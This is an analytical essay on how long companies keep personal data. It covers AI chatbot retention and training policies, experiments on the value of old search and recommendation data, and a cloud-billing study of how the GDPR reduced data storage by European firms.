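| Amazon (Nova) | Indefinitely | Apparently | Not stated |

xAI's Grok belongs on the list too. James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, includes it among the chatbots that collect conversations to improve their responses.

The exceptions matter as much as the main periods. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the score the systems gave it for up to seven years. If a user gives a Claude answer a thumbs up or down, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat beyond 30 days if it has already removed the link to the user's account. When a user deletes a Gemini conversation, Google keeps any copy that a human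 reviewer has seen, but disconnects it from the user's account.

Most users will stay with whatever the company chose, because people seldom change default settings. King and colleagues also object to the wording of OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing feel selfish. If few people change the setting, a company can offer an opt-out and lose very little data.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

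Until September 2025, Anthropic was the exception, training on a consumer's chats only if that person had explicitly agreed. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) replaced this with a setting that every user had to decide on, and extended retention to five years for people who allow training. Anthropic describes this as opting in, while King and colleagues call it an opt-out. Both descriptions can fit the screen that existing users saw, which reporters said asked for a decision but had the switch already set to yes.

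Anthropic said it made the change to improve its models and better detect scams and abuse. The change fits the prediction that companies will keep data longer when a new kind of algorithm raises the data's expected value. Jennifer King told Bloomberg Government that the data from people's conversations with chatbots will only become more valuable, partly because developers have already scraped most of the text available online.

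Until November 2026, Google's "Keep Activity" setting controlled both chat history and AI training for Gemini, so users who refused training lost their history. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google was splitting the setting in two. On November 30, Google announced a similar choice for Search, Maps and Shopping history in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026). These users now give up less by refusing training.

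But the Gemini update also lengthened retention for users who had asked Google to keep the least. Google raised the period for temporary chats, and for chats held with history switched off, from 72 hours to about two months. A year earlier, King and colleagues had cited the three-day limit as an example of a privacy feature that other developers could build on. OpenAI and Anthropic keep equivalent chats for up to 30 days by default, so Google's period went from a tenth of theirs to about twice theirs.

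According to a Ukrainian news report, *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026), Google presented the extension from 72 hours to two months as a safety measure for more powerful AI and did not answer a question about what had prompted it. Google still doesn't train on temporary chats, so option value isn't an obvious explanation, and a longer record may help Google catch people who misuse Gemini. But users still face the risk that a stored conversation could leak, whatever the reason for storing it.

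Fortune (2025) reported that from December 16, 2025, Meta would use conversations with Meta AI to choose people's ads and recommendations, and that people could refuse only by not using the chatbot. Make Tech Easier's *Prevent Meta AI From Using Your Chats for Targeted Ads* adds that the change left out the EU, the UK and South Korea because of their privacy laws. This is a relatively clean comparison because the company and the product were the same and the law differed. It concerns use more than retention, and Meta may only have postponed the change in those places. But it suggests that Meta held back only where the law gave it a reason to.

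OpenAI, by contrast, was legally required to keep data longer. During the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered it to preserve chats that users had deleted, and for part of 2025 many of those chats were kept past the 30 days OpenAI had promised. The order would have applied even if OpenAI had chosen a shorter period. *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (King and Saade, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI was also testing ads that draw on the content of a conversation.

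### What business customers get

The same companies offer businesses better terms. Anthropic's 2025 change to training and retention left out its commercial customers, including companies that connect their own software to Claude. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company automatically deletes what that software sends and receives within 30 days, and some customers negotiate a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI doesn't train on business data by default, and an organization can set its own retention policy for its staff's chats. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which businesses are given a protection by default that ordinary users have to find and switch on.

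So these companies can run their chatbots without training on every conversation, and can delete data quickly when a customer insists. They do this for business customers such as banks and law firms because those customers have secrets to protect, lawyers to read the contract and the option of switching to another provider. In the keep-or-delete formula, the risk of losing a business customer adds to the company's expected loss, while an ordinary user's loss of privacy mostly does not.

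Supporters of market solutions can fairly point out that no law was needed to get these terms. When buyers care and can bargain, companies limit themselves. Consumers may care less, or be happy to trade their data for a free service. But Anthropic's change covered its paid Pro and Max plans as well as free users, so payment doesn't explain the difference. Acemoglu and colleagues' model also shows why willingness to hand over data is poor evidence that people don't care.

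Business and consumer terms also differ less on storage than on training. Anthropic's business and consumer chat products both keep conversations until someone deletes them, and the company keeps flagged chats for up to two years under both sets of terms. Businesses mainly gain a promise about how their data will be used, plus automatic deletion when they connect their own software.

### Companies that did delete

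Several cases suggest that companies sometimes limit how long they keep data. Until 2020, Google stored people's search history with their accounts indefinitely unless they deleted it. That year it made automatic deletion after 18 months the default for new accounts, but left existing users' settings as they were. Since most people leave defaults alone, the change probably removed far more data than an optional delete button would have. Gemini has the same 18-month default. The 2020 change came two years after the GDPR became enforceable, so it isn't clear how much of it was voluntary.

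Facebook announced a larger deletion in November 2021. It said it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, a collection that no rival could easily have copied. A template is a set of numbers, calculated from someone's photos, that software uses to recognize their face.

Illinois law had made Facebook's face templates expensive to keep. Earlier in 2021, a court had approved a $650 million settlement of claims that Facebook had collected them in Illinois without the consent required by the state's biometric privacy law. That law also requires companies to destroy such data within three years of a person's last contact with them. The deletion is therefore good evidence that companies delete data when their expected losses rise, but weak evidence that they do so unprompted. It supports the case for liability as much as the case for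 limits.

Facebook kept DeepFace, the algorithm behind the system, and did not rule out using face recognition in later products. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the old system. Later that year Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch scam ads that use celebrities' faces and to help people get back into locked accounts. It promised to delete the new face data immediately after each comparison, a much tighter limit than it had in 2011.

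Some companies have never collected much. King and colleagues note that Apple doesn't use its customers' data to train AI, and that Proton, a company known for encrypted email, keeps no logs of its chatbot conversations. Tinfoil, a smaller company, runs models on secure hardware designed to let customers verify their privacy. These businesses show that a company can offer a chatbot without keeping an archive of conversations. Apple makes most of its money from devices and Proton sells privacy itself, so both lose less by limiting the data they keep than a company whose main product is the model would.

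Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer in London, raised a more general objection, telling Bloomberg Government that needing less data can be a competitive advantage. Training on ten times as much data takes more energy, time and money, and Ustaran said the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched other open models with much less data. This is a good reason to train on less data but a weaker reason to keep less, because a developer that wants only the best conversations benefits from a large store to pick from.

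### What a published policy can't show

Nearly everything known about how chatbot companies retain data comes from the companies' own documents. King and colleagues found these hard to piece together even as professional researchers. OpenAI described its practices across six documents, and several companies updated their policies during the study. The policies also rely on the word "may". Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023), which Meta was still editing in November 2025, says its AIs "may retain and use" what users share in a chat. That would be true whether Meta kept every chat for ten years or almost none.

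A retention period also covers only the stored copy. Anthropic tells users that turning off training or deleting a chat won't remove their data from models it has already trained or from training runs already in progress. Users can't tell from the period who reads their chats while the company has them. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing conversations for Meta. The contractors said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

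Outsiders can't easily check whether companies delete data. A chat that disappears from the screen may remain in a backup or a separate file, and regulators investigating companies have sometimes found data that the companies had promised to delete.

Companies can also fail or change hands. In November 2026 the stored chats of 20 million users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, became part of a bankruptcy sale, according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*. Many people treat those characters as friends or partners. Users could not have learned from the company's retention policy who would own their conversations a few years later.

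## Experiments on how much old data improves an algorithm

Supporters of legal limits expect companies to keep personal data because it may be useful to later algorithms. A company can test part of this expectation by running the same algorithm on the data it already holds, with and without the older records, and measuring how much worse the results are without them.

Published experiments seldom directly measure how much old data improves an algorithm. Most vary the amount of data without accounting for its age. A retention limit that deletes the oldest records changes both. A limit may instead keep the records and remove only the details that tie them to a person, as the search engines did between 2008 and 2011. An algorithm may still perform well after one of these losses but badly after another.

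### Search engines that shortened their logs

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, studied the effects of the changes that Yahoo and Bing made in those years. They used weekly figures from Experian Hitwise, a company that measures web traffic, on which sites British users visited straight after Google, Yahoo or Bing. They assumed that someone who went directly to another search page, on the same engine or a rival's, probably hadn't found what they wanted. If shorter logs made Yahoo's results worse, more of its users should have gone straight to another search page.

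They used a method called difference-in-differences to compare the engine that changed its policy with the two that, on their account, didn't. If everyone searches more in January, the extra searches affect all three engines and drop out of the comparison.

The figures below are changes, in percentage points, in the share of clicks leaving a search engine that went to an average search site. That share was 0.85% overall. A positive number means more repeat searching. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which are rough ranges for the true effect, calculated from Chiou and Tucker's standard errors.

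| Policy change | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 18 months to 6 | −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.03) | −0.04 (−0.23 to 0.15) | −0.05 (−0.32 to 0.23) |
| Yahoo, 13 months to 3 | −0.01 (−0.25 to 0.22) | −0.12 (−0.51 to 0.26) | −0.17 (−0.62 to 0.28) |
| Yahoo, 3 months to 18 | 0.01 (−0.22 to 0.25) | 0.06 (−0.15 to 0.28) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |

None of the estimates is statistically significant, and all of them point slightly in the opposite direction from what one would expect if old data improved search results. People searched again a little less often after the cuts in retention and a little more often after Yahoo went back to keeping logs for longer. Chiou and Tucker conclude that historical data gives a search engine less of an advantage than people suppose, and that limits on retention may therefore do less harm.

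The result is weaker than it looks, mostly because the intervals are wide. The six-month data are consistent with a rise of 0.23 percentage points in Bing's repeat searches, which is more than a quarter of the 0.85% average. Only the two-month estimate for Bing is precise. It rules out a rise of more than about 3%, but two months is not much time for damage to show.

The measure is also crude. Someone who searches for flu symptoms and then for a nearby pharmacy counts as dissatisfied, while someone who gives up and closes the browser doesn't. Chiou and Tucker accept that they may have missed finer changes in quality.

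The timing is also a problem because Yahoo phased in its cut slowly and delayed its return to longer logs, so little of each change may have taken effect in the first months after its announcement. Google is an imperfect comparison because it had shortened its own retention period in September 2008, though Chiou and Tucker treat its policy as constant.

Finally, the engines removed only identifiers. An algorithm can count which link most people click after typing "flu symptoms" without identifying them, so the study is more relevant to the GDPR's limit on keeping identifiable data than to a rule that would delete the searches. The study also leaves out other uses of the logs, such as detecting fraud and testing new algorithms. It had no outside funding, though Tucker had received money from Google for other research.

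### What additional searches are worth

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's logs to follow 43,991 search terms for a year from each term's first appearance in the logs. They measured how often people clicked the top result as Bing gathered more data on each term. Bing keeps these records for only 24 months, so some of the terms may not have been new to it. Early searches helped far more than later ones. By their formula, going from one search to a hundred raises the click rate by about three percentage points, and the next hundred searches add about half a point. If Bing had all of Google's data, its average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

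A retention limit that cut a log from 18 months to 6, with the rest deleted outright, would remove about two thirds of the data. By the same formula, the click rate would then fall by roughly one point. A loss that small could easily fall within most of Chiou and Tucker's intervals. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because they estimated the formula on new search terms and had to extend it to popular ones.

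Five economists tested whether people care about search quality by paying Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks. For some of those offered $10, a browser extension reversed the order of the results on every page. These people rated Bing lower and clicked on ordinary results less often. But the estimated drop in Bing's market share was only 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from no drop to about nine points. In a simulation, forcing Google to share its data with Bing left Google's share of US desktop searches at 88.9%. Three of the economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

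More data makes search results a little better, but slightly better results don't win many users. Google's internal experiments, which a federal court described in its 2024 ruling against the company, also suggested that Google would not lose significant revenue if search quality dropped significantly. On this evidence, improving search is a weak reason for a company to keep its logs longer. Targeting ads might be a stronger one.

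### Rare searches

Common and rare searches differ in a way that the average doesn't show. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues persuaded Cliqz, a small German search engine, to rerun 5,000 searches in April 2020, keeping the algorithm the same but varying the share of its user data from 0.1% to 100%. People who didn't know which engine had produced the results then rated a sample of them.

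For popular searches, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, but for rare searches it was still improving when Cliqz used all of it. Rare searches made up 74% of the traffic, although a search that is rare among Cliqz's few users may be common on Google.

Klein and colleagues shrank the data evenly rather than removing the oldest records first. The result still matters for retention, because a small company can gather data on rare searches only by collecting it over time. If people type a phrase once a week, a 90-day log contains it about 13 times and an 18-month log about 78 times. Either log collects plenty of data on popular searches within days.

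The method probably overstates the loss for the rarest searches. Klein and colleagues scaled down the number of clicks on each link and rounded down, so a link that one person had clicked disappeared even when Cliqz kept 90% of its data. They consider their results conservative for other reasons. For example, they didn't retrain the algorithm on the smaller dataset, and retraining would probably have made it worse.

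Cliqz had collected all this data in anonymized form, which suggests a search engine can get much of the benefit from counts of clicks without keeping a file on each person. The danger to privacy comes largely from such files. When AOL released the searches of 658,000 users under numbers instead of names, reporters identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches over time.

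But data tied to individual users has some value too. Klein and colleagues cite a study of Yahoo data by Schaefer and Sapi, who found that a search engine learns faster from additional searches when it can track individual users. That fits the reason Yahoo gave in 2011 for keeping its logs longer.

### User data in the case against Google

A US court has given user data more weight than Chiou and Tucker's results suggest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements. In September 2025 it ordered Google to share data with some competitors, including which links people click and how long they hover over them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the court called this data "the bread and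 butter of Google's scale advantage."

Oard (2023), the opposing party's expert, told the court in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* that Google's expert, Edward Fox, had substantially understated how much user data improves search results.

The court's finding is compatible with Allcott and colleagues' small estimates, because data can give Google an advantage in quality even if few people switch search engines because of it. The finding also concerns scale, which for Google comes mostly from the huge number of people searching at any moment. Last week's clicks can be very valuable even if clicks from five years ago are worth almost nothing. In its commentary on the ruling, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, argues that part of Google's advantage in deciding which web pages to revisit comes from the volume of signals it receives about pages that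 may have changed recently.

### Recommendations from fewer ratings

Computer scientists have tested data minimization more directly, usually on systems that recommend films or businesses. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) used data from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films. The researchers hid most of the ratings from 30% of these people from the algorithm, then used it to predict how those people had scored other films.

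The table shows the typical error, in stars, when the algorithm was given a random selection of each person's ratings, which range from half a star to five. The nearest-neighbor method predicts your rating from the ratings of the people most similar to you. Matrix factorization describes each person and each film with a few dozen numbers and combines them to predict the rating.

| Ratings visible per person | Share of ratings hidden | Error, matrix factorization | Error, nearest neighbors |
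|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.876 | 1.062 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.861 | 1.051 |
| 7 | 90% | 0.843 | 1.013 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.828 | 0.963 |
| All | 0% | 0.818 | 0.915 |

With matrix factorization, hiding 90% of someone's ratings raised the error by only 3%, and the ranking of the top ten films was no worse. Biega and colleagues warn against reading too much into such small differences, because people mostly give similar scores, with three of the ten possible scores accounting for 61% of all ratings.

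The bigger limitation is that the other 70% of people kept their full histories in the system. The algorithm could predict a person's tastes from one rating because it had so much data on similar people. Acemoglu and colleagues' model of data markets relies on the same mechanism. The experiment therefore shows that one person can withhold data without making their own recommendations much worse, but not that recommendations would stay as good if a law limited everyone's data at once.

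Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, used diminishing returns to decide when to stop collecting data. An algorithm typically performs poorly when it has little data, then improves steadily as it gets more, until further data barely helps. Their system collects ratings in small batches. After each batch, it estimates how performance improves with more data, and it stops when the expected improvement from one more rating falls below a threshold. They argue that collection beyond that point would be hard to justify as "necessary" under the GDPR.

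On one set of Google reviews, their rule stopped after collecting 41% of the available ratings, very close to the 42% at which a system with perfect knowledge of the curve would have stopped. The usual way of estimating such curves would have collected 62%, because it assumes that the steady improvement of the middle phase will continue.

The stopping point depends heavily on the threshold, though. In another test on the same reviews, in which the system chose which ratings to ask for, the ideal stopping point was 21% of the data at the loosest threshold and 96% at a threshold five times stricter. Someone has to decide how small an improvement is too small to justify collecting more personal data, since that can't be read off the curve. Shanmugam and colleagues add that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of algorithm that needs a lot of data.

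### People who lose when the average holds

Biega and colleagues found that the overall spread of errors looked much the same after minimization, but some individuals' recommendations got a lot worse, and it was hard to predict whose. With the nearest-neighbor method, six characteristics, such as how many films people had rated and how varied their tastes were, together explained at most a tenth of the differences in loss.

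When the system kept only people's favorite films, harsh critics got worse recommendations, probably because a critic's favorite might have only three stars and look mediocre next to other people's ratings.

Biega and colleagues report that the people who tended to lose most from minimization had the lowest errors beforehand, so the system had been serving them well. This is evidence against their suggestion that minimization hurts people whom the system already serves badly.

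Shanmugam and colleagues found that recommendations got worse for about 20% of users as the system collected more of their ratings. Part of this is probably noise, since they had few ratings to test each person's results on. They also found that systems that choose which users to ask for data can collect most of it from a small group.

All this makes the GDPR's requirement that data be "limited to what is necessary" harder to interpret. A company that needs good results only on average can hold much less data than one that must serve every user well. The GDPR also requires data to be "adequate", which can mean collecting more about groups that a dataset underrepresents. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) points out that a company that holds no sensitive data, such as ethnicity, will find it harder to check whether its system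 treats groups fairly. The paper still concludes that systems could use much less data than they do. These findings are a better argument for making exceptions to limits than for having no limits.

### How quickly data goes stale

How quickly data becomes outdated depends on what it describes. News and fashions change much faster than genes. Biega and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which matrix-factorization systems performed well with only the last one to seven days of some users' ratings, especially when few users restricted their data. By contrast, Klein and colleagues cite research on Amazon data by Bajari and others in which predictions kept improving as the history grew longer, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

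When Biega and colleagues limited the nearest-neighbor method to 15 ratings per person, its error was slightly higher with the most recent ratings (0.974) than with a random selection (0.963). But they tested the predictions on films from each person's whole history. Companies want to know what someone will watch next, and recent ratings might predict that better. People were also hardest to identify from their most recent ratings, perhaps because many people rate the same new releases at the same time.

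Chiou and Tucker suggest that old logs may add little because people increasingly want current results. They also note that 20% of the searches Google received each day had not appeared in the previous 90 days. This could support either short or long retention, because no log helps with a phrase nobody has typed before, but only a log longer than 90 days would contain a phrase last typed four months ago.

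The experiment needed for chatbots is to train the same model with and without users' conversations, and then with conversations of different ages. Outsiders can't do this unless a developer gives them access to its logs, as Bing and Cliqz did. Biega and Finck cite research that also found diminishing returns in language modeling, but that research doesn't measure how much conversations improve a model already trained on most of the public internet.

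Before Anthropic changed its policy in 2025, its models competed with those of companies that trained on chats by default. This is some indirect evidence that a huge store of conversations wasn't essential, although differences in staff, computing power and other data make the comparison rough.

Parts of old chatbot conversations may also lose their training value at different rates. The chatbot's replies come from an outdated model and are probably poor examples for a new one. Users' questions and corrections should stay useful for longer, because they show what people want. What someone told a chatbot about a chronic illness could interest an advertiser or an insurer for decades, whether or not it improves the model.

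### When companies keep data on belief alone

These results can be used to argue for or against a law. If old data adds little, a legal limit does little harm and companies have less reason to resist it, but they also have less reason to keep the data, so a law may not be needed. If old data adds a lot, companies won't delete it voluntarily, but a law that forces them to will destroy useful data.

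The dilemma assumes that companies know what their data is worth. If they don't, there are four cases:

| | Companies believe old data is worth little | Companies believe old data is worth a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **It is worth little** | They delete it, and a law changes little | They keep it, and a law reduces the risk to people at little cost |
| **It is worth a lot** | They delete data that could have been useful, and a law makes this worse | They keep it, and a law is worthwhile only if the harm to others exceeds the value |

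The case for a law is strongest in the top right cell, where companies hoard data that isn't worth much. Judging by the evidence from search and recommendations, many records belong there, at least for improving results. This evidence is less informative about advertising, or about rare searches at small companies.

A company might overestimate the value of its data for several reasons. Shanmugam and colleagues found that the common ways of estimating performance curves predict too much improvement from additional data, so a manager who extrapolates from early gains will want to keep collecting. Managers are also blamed for deleting data the company later needs, but not for keeping an archive that turns out to be useless. And a company can copy its rivals without measuring what the data contributes; Yahoo went back to longer logs partly because its rivals had them.

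Large technology companies have less excuse for not running these experiments, since they test changes to their products all the time and could easily compare an algorithm trained on six months of data with one trained on three years. But even a careful test measures only how much old data helps the current algorithm with its current task. A company that finds its old records add nothing now can still keep them, because no experiment can rule out that a better algorithm will make them useful later.

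## What the GDPR did to the amount of data companies store

A company that would rather keep its old records may delete them if a law makes keeping them expensive enough. The GDPR is a good test because in May 2018 it raised the cost of holding personal data across the EU, while most companies that did business only in the United States faced no similar increase. But companies don't publish how much data they store, so most research on the GDPR has looked at what outsiders can observe, such as website trackers, apps and investment.

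*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) gets around this by using billing records from one of the largest cloud providers, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet. The paper doesn't name the provider. One of the four economists who wrote it, Sida Peng, works at Microsoft Research.

### Measuring storage from cloud bills

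A cloud provider charges by usage, so its records show how much data each customer stores and how much computing it does every month. Demirer and colleagues measured storage in gigabytes and computing in core-hours, the number of processor cores a customer rents multiplied by the hours it runs them.

The sample has 37,304 companies that used the provider continuously for a full year, starting two years before the GDPR. About 43% sell services other than software, 25% are software companies, and the rest include manufacturers, shops and insurers. Just under half are European, counting British companies.

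In this study, a company counts as European if it used only European data centers before the GDPR, and as American if it used only American ones. Companies that used both are left out. The labels matched the location of the company's headquarters 98% of the time. The excluded companies are mostly multinationals, which the GDPR covers only in part and which can move data between continents.

### Comparing European and American companies

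Cloud storage was growing quickly in these years, so comparing European companies before and after May 2018 would mostly measure that growth. Difference-in-differences, the method Chiou and Tucker used on search engines, removes that growth from the comparison.

Suppose an American retailer's stored data grew from 100 to 200 terabytes in the two years after early 2018, while a similar French retailer's grew from 50 to 75. If the French retailer had also doubled its storage, it would have 100 terabytes. It has 75, so the estimated effect of the GDPR is a 25% reduction, even though the French retailer deleted nothing and stores more than before.

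Demirer and colleagues do this for thousands of companies at once with a regression, which in words is:

*log of storage = the company's usual level + the trend among similar companies + the GDPR effect + chance*

The first term removes permanent differences between companies, such as one being a hundred times larger than another. For the second, they divide the companies into 110 groups, by 11 industries and ten levels of earlier cloud use, and let each group follow its own trend from quarter to quarter. A large software company in Germany is therefore compared with large American software companies. The GDPR effect applies only to European companies after the law took effect. They estimate it separately for the first year and for June 2019 to March 2020, and stop there to keep the pandemic out of the results.

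All this assumes that, without the GDPR, storage at European companies would have grown at the same rate as at similar American ones. Nobody can observe that, but storage in the two groups followed nearly the same trend in the two years before the law.

The regression uses logarithms, so it measures proportional changes and gives every company equal weight. The result describes a typical company, and the total amount of data stored in Europe could have changed by a larger or smaller percentage.

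### How much less European companies stored

In the first year after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 12.9% less data than comparable American ones, and in the second year they stored 25.7% less. Computing fell by 7.8% in the first year and 15.4% in the second. Among companies that used both storage and computing services, the amount of data stored per unit of computing fell by 13.1% in the second year.

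The table shows the second-year effect by industry.

| Industry | Storage | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Software | −25.3% | −15.0% |
| Other services | −18.0% | −10.0% |
| Manufacturing | −40.4% | −32.2% |
| Everything else | −35.4% | −16.3% |
| All companies | −25.7% | −15.4% |

These percentages are slightly too large because Demirer and colleagues read differences in logarithms directly as percentages, which works for small changes but overstates big ones. Converted exactly, storage fell by about 23% overall and by about 33% among manufacturers. The margin of error on the overall figure runs from roughly 19% to 26%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

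The gap grew gradually, which makes sense if companies needed time to change their systems. In one survey, only 10% of companies expected to comply before the deadline.

As with the French retailer, the gap doesn't show that companies deleted anything. NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* (2024), a plain-language summary by the American research organization that published the paper, describes European companies storing data at a slower rate than American ones. European companies may have collected less, deleted sooner or put off new projects, and the bills look the same in each case, so the result is as relevant to collection limits as to retention limits.

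### From less storage to higher costs

To estimate what this cost companies, Demirer and colleagues treat the GDPR as if it were a tax on data. A company that stores a gigabyte pays its cloud bill, and now also has to secure the gigabyte to a higher standard, answer people's requests to see or erase what is in it, and risk a fine over it. The cloud bill doesn't include these extra costs, so they infer them from how companies changed their mix of data and computing:

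1. They first measure how easily companies swap data for computing when prices change. Prices vary between data centers and over time, and companies rarely move their data because moving it is expensive. A 10% rise in the price of data relative to computing makes a software company use only about 4% less data per unit of computing, and a manufacturer about 3% less. Companies mostly need the two together.
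2. They then ask how much dearer data must have become to explain the shift in the mix after May 2018. If a company barely reacts to prices, even a small shift implies a large increase in cost. The average answer is 22.4%.
3. Data is only 23% of what these companies spend on data and computing combined, and computing is the other 77%. The combined cost therefore rises by much less than 22.4%. Calculated company by company, it rises by 3.9%.
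4. Data and computing are in turn a small part of a company's total costs. In software they make up about 11.8%, so a 5.3% increase in their cost adds about 0.62% to the total.
5. Finally, they multiply each industry's increase by the size of that industry in the euro area.

| | Software | Other services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of data | +28.1% | +20.3% | +15.3% |
| Cost of data and computing combined | +5.3% | +3.3% | +2.5% |
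| Their share of all costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Total variable cost | +0.62% | +0.16% | +0.08% |
| Euro-area cost per year | €4.0 billion | €12.5 billion | €1.6 billion |

The total is €18.1 billion a year. The same calculation produces both the billions that opponents of the GDPR can quote and the fractions of a percent that supporters can quote.

The estimated percentage increases are more reliable than the €18.1 billion total. Over two thirds of that total, €12.5 billion, comes from services, where the estimate applies a 0.16% increase measured on cloud customers to an industry worth €7.84 trillion. An industry total that large must include hospitals, schools and government offices, which may use data very differently from the companies in the sample. The range for services is 0.08% to 0.26%, so even if the model is right, the services figure could be anywhere from about €6 billion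 to €20 billion.

The cost estimates have also changed between versions of the paper. In their December 2024 draft, Demirer and colleagues reported the same falls in storage and computing, but a 20% rise in the cost of data, a 0.47% rise in software companies' total costs and about €16 billion a year.

These figures cover only variable costs, which grow with the amount of data. They leave out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer or building a system to handle requests, and any effect on innovation. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put average compliance spending at between $3 million and $13.2 million, depending on which companies answered. The variable cost of data also rose more for small companies, by 29% for the smallest fifth and 14% for the largest.

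The calculation also excludes the law's benefits. Demirer, who works at the business school MIT Sloan, told the school that the study "has nothing to say about its benefits for consumers" and that a full accounting might overwhelmingly favor the law.

### How much companies valued the data they gave up

Companies stored about a quarter less data when the GDPR made it about 22% more expensive. If a batch of data cost $100 a month to hold before the GDPR and $122 after, a company that gave it up because of the increase must have thought it worth between $100 and $122 a month. This suggests that a quarter of the data companies would otherwise have stored was worth little more to them than it had cost to hold, so a law that removed it cost them very little.

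That would fit with companies keeping data that isn't worth much. But the inference is weaker than it looks, because the 22.4% comes entirely from the change in the mix of data and computing, not from the fall in storage.

Manufacturers cut storage the most but have the smallest estimated increase in the cost of data, because they cut computing nearly as much and their mix of the two hardly changed. With the elasticities and cost shares that Demirer and colleagues use, and output held constant, the estimated cost increases would reduce storage by only about 13% in software, 7% in other services and 4% in manufacturing, compared with measured falls of 25%, 18% and 40%.

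Something else must therefore have reduced storage, possibly cancelled projects. The GDPR requires a risk assessment for some new uses of data, and Demirer and colleagues note that companies may have dropped some projects because of this requirement. Cancelling a project removes both its storage and its computing, so the mix of the two stays about the same and the method measures almost no cost. Demirer and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate is too low if the GDPR made computing more expensive as well as data. In either case, some of the missing data may have been worth much more than $122.

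The fall in computing also suggests that companies gave up more than unused data, since deleting files that nobody opens shouldn't reduce computing much. Demirer and colleagues use this to argue that unused data can't explain the result. The argument is less convincing for companies that didn't host websites with the provider. In the paper's breakdown, their storage fell by 17% and their computing by only 6%, so much of the data they gave up could have been unused.

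Another difficulty is option value, the value of keeping data in case it is needed later. The model assumes that a company chooses its data afresh each month and can always generate as much new data as it will want, which Demirer and colleagues call a strong assumption. Under it, old data has no value beyond its current use, so the €18.1 billion doesn't include the loss of an archive that a company might have needed in 2030. Companies could take such later uses into account, however, and they still stored less, so they must have thought those uses weren't worth the trouble of complying with the GDPR.

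### Whether the data just moved

A company that stores less with one provider may be storing more with another, or on its own servers. Demirer and colleagues test this in several ways, mostly by repeating the comparison on groups of companies that are less able to move data to storage the study doesn't observe. The table shows the fall in storage in the second year, with their main result for comparison.

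| Companies included | Fall in storage |
|---|---|
| Main result | 25.7% |
| Companies that appear to use only this provider | 25.8% |
| Start-ups, which seldom own servers | 42.4% |
| Companies that used the provider throughout the two years before and after the GDPR | 37.3% |
| Companies that host websites with the provider | 42.1% |
| Companies that don't | 17.4% |
| Main sample plus companies whose industry is unknown | 15.1% |

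The fall in stored data was no smaller among companies that use only this provider, which suggests that companies weren't just moving data to rival clouds. But the market research data used to identify these companies correctly classifies only about 65% of the provider's actual customers and 63% of non-customers, so the group probably includes many companies that also have accounts with other providers.

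Start-ups are a better test of whether companies moved data to their own servers, because a young company is unlikely to buy hardware just to avoid the cloud. Start-ups' storage fell more than average. After the GDPR, European companies were also less likely than American ones to leave the cloud provider, the provider's share of European customers didn't shrink, and storage prices in Europe didn't rise relative to American prices. A large move to other systems therefore looks unlikely.

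The last row of the table is more troubling, because adding companies whose industry the provider doesn't know roughly doubles the sample and cuts the effect to 15.1%. The loss of industry trends can't be the reason, since the effect is still 26.0% when those trends are dropped from the main sample. The effect on the added companies must be much smaller, roughly 5% if the overall effect is a simple average of the two groups. These companies hold only about a tenth of the data, so the main result still fairly describes the companies that store most of it, but it is probably too high for most companies.

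Some of the fall among companies that host websites could come from the GDPR's rules on consent, which reduced what sites recorded about visitors. But there was also a 17.4% fall among companies that don't host websites, so the effect of those rules on websites doesn't explain all of the decline.

### Which data, and which rule

Demirer and colleagues can see how many gigabytes a company stores but not what the data is. The GDPR covers only personal data, which usually excludes a factory's sensor readings or a studio's raw video. If half of a company's stored data is personal and the company cuts only that half, a 26% fall in total storage means it stores 52% less personal data than it otherwise would.

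Manufacturers' personnel files and customer lists take up little space, so a 40% fall in storage can't come mostly from them. Demirer and colleagues reply that American surveys show manufacturers using a lot of data, including personnel, financial and customer information, but they have no comparable evidence for European manufacturers. Perhaps manufacturers found it easier to cut data of all kinds than to work out which files were personal. Or something other than the GDPR may have held back European manufacturers after 2018, which the matching trends before 2018 can't rule out.

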